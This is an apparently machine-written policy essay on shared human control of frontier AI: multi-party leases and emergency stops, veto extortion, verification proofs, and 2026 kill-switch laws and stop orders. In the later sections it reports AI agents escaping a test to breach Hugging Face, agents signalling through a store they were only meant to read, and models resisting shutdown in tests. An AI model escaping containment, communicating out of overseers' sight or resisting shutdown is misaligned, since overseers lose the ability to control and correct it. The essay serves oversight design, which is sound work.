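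Cutting the network is less complete than cutting the power. It stops users from reaching the model and the model from acting on outside systems, but a task already running on the machines can continue until the lease runs out. A working gate then stops the model because the renewals can't get through, but if the gate is faulty, only a power cut will stop the model.

A remote off switch is a target for attackers. Anderson and Fuloria studied the switches that energy companies were about to install in hundreds of millions of electricity meters. They feared that an attacker could take over a control centre, cut power to millions of homes, and then change the meters' keys so that the company couldn't restore it. They looked to the shared control of nuclear weapons for ways to restore power after such an attack.

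Anderson and Fuloria suggested that taking over the meters of an energy company whose key had been stolen should require two companies to act together, or one company and the regulator. If a second company could do this alone, a thief with its key could use the same power to spread an attack. The regulator's equipment could limit takeovers to a few thousand a day. They discussed keeping a backup key in a bank vault and letting the regulator obtain the key only through a court. They proposed giving customers about fourteen days' notice before moving them to prepayment, so that people would spot an attack before it took effect. They also noted that many prepayment meters have a button that releases a small reserve of electricity.

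Joint authority to restore service would suit the five keyholders well. A limit on takeovers helps when there are millions of meters, but one wrongful order is enough to stop a single model. Fourteen days' notice would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop. A local button to restore power would be dangerous if it also restarted the model, because anyone in control of the building could press it. Anderson and Fuloria also reject an emergency "on" switch for everyone, because criminals could use it to steal electricity.

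The breaker also needs protection against an attacker who changes its keys. If the two keyholders needed to open it could also replace its public keys, a thief with two stolen keys could permanently lock out the others. Opening the breaker should therefore take two keyholders, while closing it again or changing its keys should take four.

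## Preventing needless shutdowns, threats and capture

If any two keyholders can cut the model's power, they can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones. Critch and Krueger warn that stakeholders might shut down their components so often that the system becomes useless and not worth sharing. This could happen without malice if there were widespread doubt or disagreement about whether the system was working correctly. Better tools for explaining an AI system's behaviour and for settling disagreements about facts and plans might help.

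They also warn that once a society's well-being depends on a powerful AI system, a malicious party with access to the off switch could easily abuse it to make threats. They propose restricting that access to trustworthy institutions, and they see the danger as a general argument against building any AI system whose sudden shutdown would do widespread harm.

### What a veto is worth

A simple example shows how much a keyholder could extort. Suppose Alpha and Beta are the only keyholders, and either can stop the model. Sharing the model is worth 10 a week to each of them. If the sharing breaks down, each works alone, which is worth 4 a week. If Beta refuses to renew the lease unless Alpha pays, Alpha is better off paying anything less than 6 a week than losing the model.

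But Beta would also lose 6 by stopping the model. If Alpha refuses to pay, Beta gets 10 by letting the model run and 4 by stopping it, so it should back down. If Alpha knows this, it has no reason to pay. The threat works only if Alpha believes Beta would carry it out. Beta could try to convince Alpha by handing its key to an automatic service that Beta can't override and that approves leases only after a payment. Alpha has the same veto and could do the same to Beta.

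A keyholder with a better alternative can make more believable threats. The table assumes that working alone is still worth 4 to Alpha. It also assumes that the two bargain as equals, so each gets what it could earn alone plus half of what sharing adds.

| Value to Beta of working alone | What stopping the model costs Beta | What Alpha pays Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Nothing |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | Nothing, because Beta gains 1 | 3.5 |
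| 17 | Nothing, because Beta gains 7 | No payment is enough |

In the last row, Beta would need at least 7 to stay and Alpha would pay at most 6, so Beta leaves and builds its own system.

How much Beta can demand also depends on Alpha's alternative to a deal. If Alpha could earn 8 alone, Beta could extract at most 2. But if Alpha's country ran its hospitals and power grid on the model, and a sudden stop left it 90 worse off than having nothing, Beta could demand up to 100. Keeping an older model or a manual procedure ready therefore protects against extortion as well as accidents.

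*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a worse case. If several states must sign every update to locked AI chips, a state that has secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips but not its own. A keyholder with a hidden copy of a shared model would have a similar reason to stop the official copy.

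Repeated dealings can help or hurt the extorter. If Alpha responds to a demand by ending the partnership for good, Beta gains at most 6 once and loses 6 every week after that. This should deter Beta unless the partnership is about to end anyway. But Beta could stop the model for a week to prove it is serious. It would lose 6, then recover the loss in three weeks if Alpha began paying 2 a week. Small demands are the hardest to resist, because Alpha would have to give up 6 a week to avoid paying 2. The parties could ban such payments in their agreement, though a government can easily disguise one as a trade concession.

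If stopping the model takes more than one refusal, a keyholder who wants to extort the others must find accomplices. Suppose each of the five keyholders gets 10 from sharing and 4 alone. If one refusal stops the model, a single keyholder can demand up to 6 from each of the other four, or 24 in total. If stopping it takes two refusals, a pair can demand 18, or 9 each. If it takes three, the three can demand only 12, or 4 each, which is less than the 6 each would lose by carrying out the threat. However, Beta and its government may act together, so restraining them could take a threshold of three. With the error rates used earlier, the keyholders would then miss far more real dangers.

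It would also let any three keyholders run the model for their own benefit. Aarne and Petrie point out that states without enough votes to block a rule could become its target. The others might slow down a type of chip or model that one state mainly uses, or try to force a leading developer to share its technology. They therefore expect each major state to insist on a veto. A veto protects a state from the majority but also lets that state make demands on the others, so no threshold removes both dangers. Aarne and Petrie say some people might welcome this leverage if a minority used it to secure a fairer share of the benefits or stricter safety rules.

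### When a party would rather build its own system

Aarne and Petrie analyse a similar choice between two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. If both keep the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one leaves, both race to build the most powerful AI. Leaving pays if

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1

Here *W* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *q* is the chance that the state that leaves first wins if there is no catastrophe. With their example values of 1.5 for *W* and 10% for *p*, leaving is worthwhile only if *q* is above 74%. If *W* is 2, the threshold drops to 56%, and *p* would have to be about one in three to bring it back to 75%.

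The result depends on guesses about what governments value. The model also assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie call unrealistic. A state that minds losing less than the model assumes has more reason to gamble.

The same inequality applies to the decision to join the agreement. A front-runner with an 80% chance of winning would rather race than join if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is greater than 1. It would prefer the agreement if it estimated the risk at more than about 17%, or if the weaker side offered it slightly better terms.

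For the five keyholders, *q* depends mainly on how soon the others notice and can respond when one of them starts building its own system. If locked chips still restrict the others after one party has broken free, that party gains time. An agreement could release everyone as soon as one party leaves, but this would restart the race at full speed.

### Vetoes and the information that voters need

Sastry and colleagues say that joint control over large training runs could spread power by making it harder for one actor to act alone in ways that affect everybody. But it could also concentrate "enormous power in the hands of every party" with a right to veto technical advances. They note that well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable progress in other fields, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

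The same thing could happen to safety rules. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, every approving state must sign each change to the rules on AI chips, so the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become. The parties would therefore need different approval thresholds for running the model, where a veto favours caution, and for adding restrictions, where a veto protects whatever the rules already allow.

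Sastry and colleagues raise the separate problem that people can't vote sensibly on a training run without knowing its relevant features, which the developer may want to keep secret. Leading AI companies increasingly withhold details such as how much computation they used, because a rival could use them to estimate what a copy would cost. They keep some of these details even from most of their own staff. Beta therefore has to judge Alpha's model using the information that Alpha least wants Beta to have. Alpha could show everything to the inspectorate alone, but then the other keyholders would all rely on the same report, including any mistakes in it.

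Sastry and colleagues suggest that *zero-knowledge proofs* might help. These convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, Alpha wants to convince a colour-blind inspector that two balls differ in colour without saying which is which. The inspector hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks Alpha whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, Alpha could only guess, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row.

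The developer of an AI model first publishes a commitment to its weights. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer can then prove that these weights reach a claimed score on a public test, and can't pass off other weights as the committed ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also describes proofs that a given model produced a given output, that each step of training used the committed data, and that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. This last kind suits the inspectorate, which could choose 1,000 dangerous requests after Alpha had committed to the weights. Alpha could then prove the model's claimed score without handing over the weights.

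Such a proof doesn't cover requests the inspectorate didn't think of. It also can't show that the test measures danger well, that Alpha will use the model for the stated purpose, or that Alpha has no other model. Proofs about training also depend on an honest account of the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that somebody has authenticated the dataset, as does earlier work on proofs of training. If Alpha left its most worrying data out of the dataset it declared, someone would have to find that out by other means.

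The proofs are also far too slow for frontier models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that they have been demonstrated on small models, but that proving a frontier model's output would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. None of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving how a model was trained is even harder, because training takes much longer and involves far more computation. In 2026, keyholders would instead have to rely on inspectors who see the secrets and promise not to reveal them.

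### Remedies and the weaknesses they bring

Under the compromise suggested earlier, a lone keyholder can pause the model for only a day unless a second joins it. Alpha then loses about 0.9 instead of 6, so the keyholder can't demand much by threatening a pause. But Beta could pause the model on the day Alpha needs it most, or several keyholders could take turns pausing it. Limiting each to one pause every three months would prevent this, though a keyholder that had used its pause would be helpless if it then found a real danger.

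The rule for extending a stop also matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, keeps some rule changes in force only if an executive council later approves them, and it gives every council member a veto. If the keyholders applied that rule to emergency stops, any one of them could end a stop by vetoing an extension that the other four wanted.

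Aarne and Petrie propose that all the approving states must sign any new set of rules for the chips, but that a majority can extend the existing rules when they can't agree on new ones. No single state can then win concessions by threatening to let the rules expire. If an extension needs too few signatures, though, a small group could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Signing devices that number every signature might prevent this, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

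If keyholders had to publish their evidence when they refused a lease, Beta would find it harder to pass off a commercial demand as a safety concern. Critch and Krueger imagine a moderation service that flags an overseer's possible conflict of interest and asks the overseer to reconsider or step aside. They also warn that pushing too hard for agreement could lead to groupthink. Having to publish evidence may also lead a keyholder to approve a lease when its suspicion is well-founded but vague, or when its evidence comes from a spy. A dishonest keyholder can usually invent a plausible worry.

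Keyholders would be less likely to refuse dishonestly if they risked losing a deposit. If an inquiry exposes half of all dishonest refusals, the deposit must exceed 12 to deter a keyholder that expects to extort 6. The parties must not take the deposit merely because a refusal was a false alarm. With the earlier error rates and one dangerous lease in a thousand, about 96% of a careful keyholder's refusals would be false alarms, and a keyholder that lost money on all of these would soon stop refusing. The inquiry therefore has to judge motives, which is much harder than judging facts. A rich government may also be willing to lose the deposit to stop a rival.

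Arbitration could settle a dispute within a few days, but its effect depends on the arbitrators' powers. If their ruling can replace a missing approval, they are in effect a sixth keyholder, and three keyholders who control the arbitrators can run the model. If the arbitrators can only impose fines, both refusing parties can still stop the model, and so can an extorter willing to pay the fine.

The keyholders may instead want to suspend a member they suspect of extortion or of losing its key. Cutting off the key is easier than deciding how many approvals the model should then need. Suppose the other four suspend Beta. If the model still needs four approvals, each of the four can stop it alone, as after a keyholder's death, and could use that power for extortion. If it needs only three, Alpha, its government and the inspectorate can run the model against the wishes of Beta's government. A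 majority could also use suspension to silence an honest objector. The parties could reduce that risk by requiring evidence of a stolen key or a threat, rather than just an unpopular vote, and by having every suspension expire after a month.

Reducing service gradually would make a stop less harmful, and so less useful as a threat. After one refusal the model might lose a quarter of its chips, and after two it might serve only hospitals and other essential users, though everyone would want to count as essential. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for locked chips: a veto could apply to chips for AI research, while chips that serve users fall back to stricter rules that don't allow research. They expect this fallback mode to be very hard to build at first.

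The more serious weakness is that a dangerous model would keep running. Cutting its chips by a quarter doesn't make a cyberattack a quarter less harmful. A partial stop can even create new dangers, as Critch and Krueger illustrate with air traffic control. Pilots can normally take off safely, but not while the controllers are on strike, so anything that stops the controllers from working should also stop the pilots. Similarly, if the keyholders shut down the part of an AI system that checks its work, they should also shut down the parts that act on that work.

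A short pause with published reasons seems the best of these remedies for the five keyholders, because it needs no new authority and doesn't change the stop threshold. Deposits and arbitration depend on an impartial judge, and rivals that could agree on one might need less protection from each other.

### Voting with contributions: "Resourced Authority"

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a more elaborate scheme. It proposes that the people affected by an AI agent (a system that acts on its own to carry out tasks) should decide how much computing power it gets. In each period, supporters and objectors contribute units of a special currency. For each side, the scheme adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total.

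In their example, five supporters contribute 4 units each, for a total of 20, and one objector contributes 36. But the supporters' score is (5 × 2)² = 100, and the objector's is 6² = 36, so the supporters lead by 64.

The agent runs only if the supporters' score reaches a minimum, called a quorum, and exceeds the objectors' by a set margin. The margin for starting is at least as large as the margin for continuing, so that small changes in opinion don't keep switching the agent on and off. For example, the quorum might be 80, with a lead of 50 needed to start and a lead of 20 needed to continue.

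| Supporters (4 units each) | Objectors' contributions | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 100 to 36 | The agent can start |
| 5 | 36 and 4 | 100 to 64 | It can continue but not start |
| 5 | 36 and 9 | 100 to 81 | It stops |
| 4 | None | 64 to 0 | It stops, because it misses the quorum |

If the agent wins the vote, it receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computation. A larger lead brings a larger licence, up to a safety limit that the voters can't raise. The company running the agent also posts a bond. If an investigation confirms that some objectors suffered harm, they receive the bond. Anyone can challenge that finding and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. Chandra and colleagues recommend that a halt be a pause for review rather than an instant kill switch.

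The paper contains proofs and worked examples of the scheme, but no experiment with people and no trial on a real agent. The main theorem assumes that everyone knows how much the others value the agent, but rivals would have strong reasons to conceal this.

The scheme also depends on counting voters correctly. If the lone objector split the 36 units among nine false identities, the score would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. A government among the five keyholders might likewise try to enter each of its ministries as a separate voter. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences can ignore the vote, so the keyholders would still have to share that key.

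Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme, and think a fixed safety limit must override any vote in those cases. They think the scheme best suits agents that allocate electricity or run a shared laboratory, where the harm is reversible and outsiders can verify the results. It is therefore unsuitable for the extinction risks that led Critch and Krueger to propose shared control.

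The main problem Chandra and colleagues leave open is that an agent might win over the people who vote on it, for example by behaving well until they trust it. Keyholders can be persuaded too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems changed people's views on political issues more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against the AI.

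## Who can stop a frontier model today and what a stop order reaches

No frontier developer in the United States needs another party's approval to keep its model running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that no American legal instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show new models to the government before release, but it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

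Developers can stop their own models and sometimes choose to. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April, without announcing either at the time. Also in August, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model wherever security fell short of a new standard, though development continued. According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no provision for halting a model that is already running.

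A developer's suppliers can also stop the model. A cloud company can shut down the servers it rents out, and a data centre or electricity company can cut the power. Each can act alone, but can stop only the copy it hosts or powers. The developer can restart the model elsewhere if it has another copy and enough chips, so the suppliers' ability to shut it down doesn't meet the halt condition.

Governments have to work through these companies. They issue an order, and the company that controls the machines carries it out.

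### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government.

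On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding and never published the order, which is known mainly from Anthropic's statement and press reports. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

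Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The government had begun to loosen the restrictions by 26 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

For those 19 days, the public service could run only if both Anthropic and the government consented, which resembles a two-of-two rule. But the order, as Anthropic described it, covered only foreign nationals' access, so it would not have prevented the company's American staff from running the models internally. The order also worked only because Anthropic obeyed it. Neither the cyber-defenders who lost access to Mythos nor the governments whose citizens the order targeted had a vote.

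The government can also get a company to comply without an order. In late June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, even though its agreements with the government were voluntary.

### Which governments can order a stop

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Most of the seven act on a service or its use, for example by suspending a chatbot. Only Article 93 of the EU AI Act reaches the underlying general-purpose model. It lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power concerns availability on the market, so it may not reach a model that a company runs only for itself.

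South Korea has a broader emergency power. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to carry out an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, though the recipient can refuse for good cause. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government with no dedicated body to use it. In Vietnam, state agencies can require a suspension or recall after a serious incident. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

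In the United States, the most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. A stop would go as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.
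2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which can range from suspending one account to shutting the system down.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and operating records, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
4. Officials verify this through audits, inspections or technical records.
5. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. It can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

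Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers. If a company defied an order, the department could fine it up to $20 million a day, and the Attorney General could take it to court. The fine may not be enough, because a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would take in more than the fine each day.

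The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the breach that drew attention to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others.

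By early October at least ten more members of Congress had cosponsored the bill, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. On 26 November it was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Other American proposals divide the power differently. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the developer decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent in September, but a single objection, from Senator Rand Paul, blocked it (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let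 Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch and speed up independent oversight. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among recent proposals to require such switches. Perez reported in October that American AI instruments still did not let anyone halt a running system.

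| Measure | Who may order a stop | Who carries it out | Whether anyone else must agree | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Anthropic | No | Access restored by 1 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | No, but the Secretary must consult two other officials | In committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company | No | Fast-track attempt blocked in September 2026 |
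| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The model's provider | No | Law |
| South Korea's emergency shutdown | Head of any central government agency | Developer, provider or user | No, but the recipient can refuse for good cause | Law |
| Vietnam's AI law | State agencies | Developer or provider | No | Law |

None of these measures requires a second party's consent to run the model, so none creates shared control. The AI Kill Switch Act also doesn't state what a company must do to end a shutdown, whereas the keyholders in a lease system would know in advance how many approvals a restart needed.

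### Following a stop order from the application to the chip

An AI agent usually consists of a model that decides what to do next and a separate program that carries out the steps, often on another company's servers. Stopping one can leave the other running. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene.

| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
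| The agent's access to tools and services | The company using the agent | The program, which may try another tool or route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The model, and any new copy of the program on another server |
| The model's output | The model's developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The model's servers | The model's developer | The agent's program and the requests it has already sent |
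| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already sold, because export controls govern purchases and not use |
| The power supply | The data centre or electricity company | Anything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

No law in force extends a stop order to the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. Chip locks that require renewed permission are still proposals.

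Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stress that every level allows both narrow and broad interventions. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial model. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, officials may need the cooperation of more companies and several broad measures, which would disrupt more innocent users.

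Whoever issues a stop order has to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. In the Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, even a government with full legal powers would not have known which developer to order to stop. The agents were also communicating through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. None of the laws Perez examined addresses that channel.

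### Copies, open weights and actions already taken

A stop order binds the company that receives it, but not everyone who has the model. Regulators struggle to confirm even that a company has deleted its own copy. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Perez notes that outsiders can't easily check this, partly because further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

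A stop order to the developer of an open-weight model doesn't stop the copies that others have already downloaded. None of the forty instruments addresses the platforms that distribute models. A law that addressed them could slow further downloads but couldn't recall existing copies. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its modified versions, but only the copies they still controlled.

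National borders also limit a stop order. If a company runs a model in several countries, a court may hesitate to order it to stop everywhere. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld a worldwide order to remove search results, but the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a different case. A foreign company that holds its own copy of the model may be beyond the court's reach.

Even a complete shutdown doesn't undo an agent's actions, such as sending messages or making payments, and other programs may continue to act on its instructions. Stopping halfway through a task can also cause harm, for example by leaving a database partly changed. The EU AI Act provides for high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state, and none of the laws specifies the order in which to stop an agent's parts.

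In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez examined 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He set aside 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

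Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system in 972, or 80%. A company that withdrew its product after the harm was complete didn't count as stopping it. People or institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
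| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing means of stopping the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For example, American courts kept using the COMPAS system to predict reoffending for years after researchers had documented racial bias in its scores. Neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it.

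The finding on legal authority is less secure than the 80% figure suggests, because it depends heavily on how incidents are classified. Perez classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because he judged that the main thing missing was a legal duty to act, although he acknowledges that reliable screening is also technically infeasible. Such content falls mainly among the informational, economic and social harms. In the extreme case where all 236 informational harms in the legal group counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 43%. The two models also agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible.

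The database records things that went wrong, so it isn't a representative sample of AI use. A quick stop that prevented harm is less likely to have made the news.

The results for agents are the most relevant to frontier models. In 30 of the 35 cases where an agent could have been stopped but something was missing, the missing piece was technical. Most of these cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. Still, they suggest that legal authority alone won't be enough to stop a system that acts on its own.

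### Arguments for and against a legal kill switch

A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another supporter argues that developers with good controls will release products faster and win more customers. The first argument is stronger, because if customers reward such controls, companies have a reason to build them without a law. In a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, half of American adults wanted a pause in AI development, and six in ten rated the possibility that AI will someday destroy humanity as at least a moderate risk.

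The AI Kill Switch Act settles who would pull the switch, but not the other doubts that Klaassen and Frazier raise in the legal publication Lawfare. The bill lists ways to restrict the model, but none that act on the rented servers, the chips or the power supply. One of its triggers is a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could cover a coding assistant that cheats on a task, though the response would have to be proportionate.

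Senator Paul worries that a broad mandate would reach search engines and medical software. The thresholds in Lieu's bill exclude most small products, but a hospital's software may depend on a large model that the bill covers. The bill requires officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. It also suggests moving essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

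A government that can stop a model alone can also do so by mistake, or threaten a stop to extract concessions. Under the bill, the company's appeal, the court's review and the report to Congress all come after the order. Requiring the Secretary of Commerce to agree, rather than just be consulted, would add a check beforehand. If the two officials judged independently and had the same error rates as the keyholders, needless stops would fall from 2% to 0.04%, but missed dangers would rise from 20% to 36%. In practice both would probably read the same intelligence reports, so the second signature would prevent fewer needless stops than this. Getting it would also take time, which a fast-moving incident might not allow.

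### Whether any outsider has a veto

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and coordinating the pace of development at agreed checkpoints. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and OpenAI committed to accepting evaluators. Perez points out that the proposal covers how fast companies develop new models but not who may stop a model that is already running.

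Embedded evaluators could still give outsiders direct knowledge of a rival's or a company's model, which outsiders otherwise lack. But the evaluators would be keyholders only if the model couldn't run without their approval. Otherwise, a company could hear an evaluator's objection and run the model anyway.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, calls on each company to have internal controls, an internal team, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. All but the auditor belong to the company, so they would count as one keyholder. The auditor is independent, but the accord is voluntary and contains no provision for stopping a system, so it doesn't provide a veto.

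In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes that a world leader who finds evidence that a system trained with a certain amount of computing power is catastrophically dangerous would alert the others. Each country would then shut down all systems trained with a similar amount. The group compares this to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two sides test every hour. It suggests a similar drill in which all advanced AI services would shut down completely for five minutes every six months, with penalties for anyone who fails to comply.

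Such drills would interrupt service for only ten minutes a year, and they could reveal broken contact lists, untested switches and hospitals without a working backup. They would be a poor test for hidden copies, because a government could switch off its public services on schedule while a secret model kept running. The plan also leaves each government in charge of its own switch, so any one of them could refuse to join a worldwide stop and keep its systems running. To give the others a veto, the services would have to run on shared leases. The drill would then test whether the models stop when the approvals stop.
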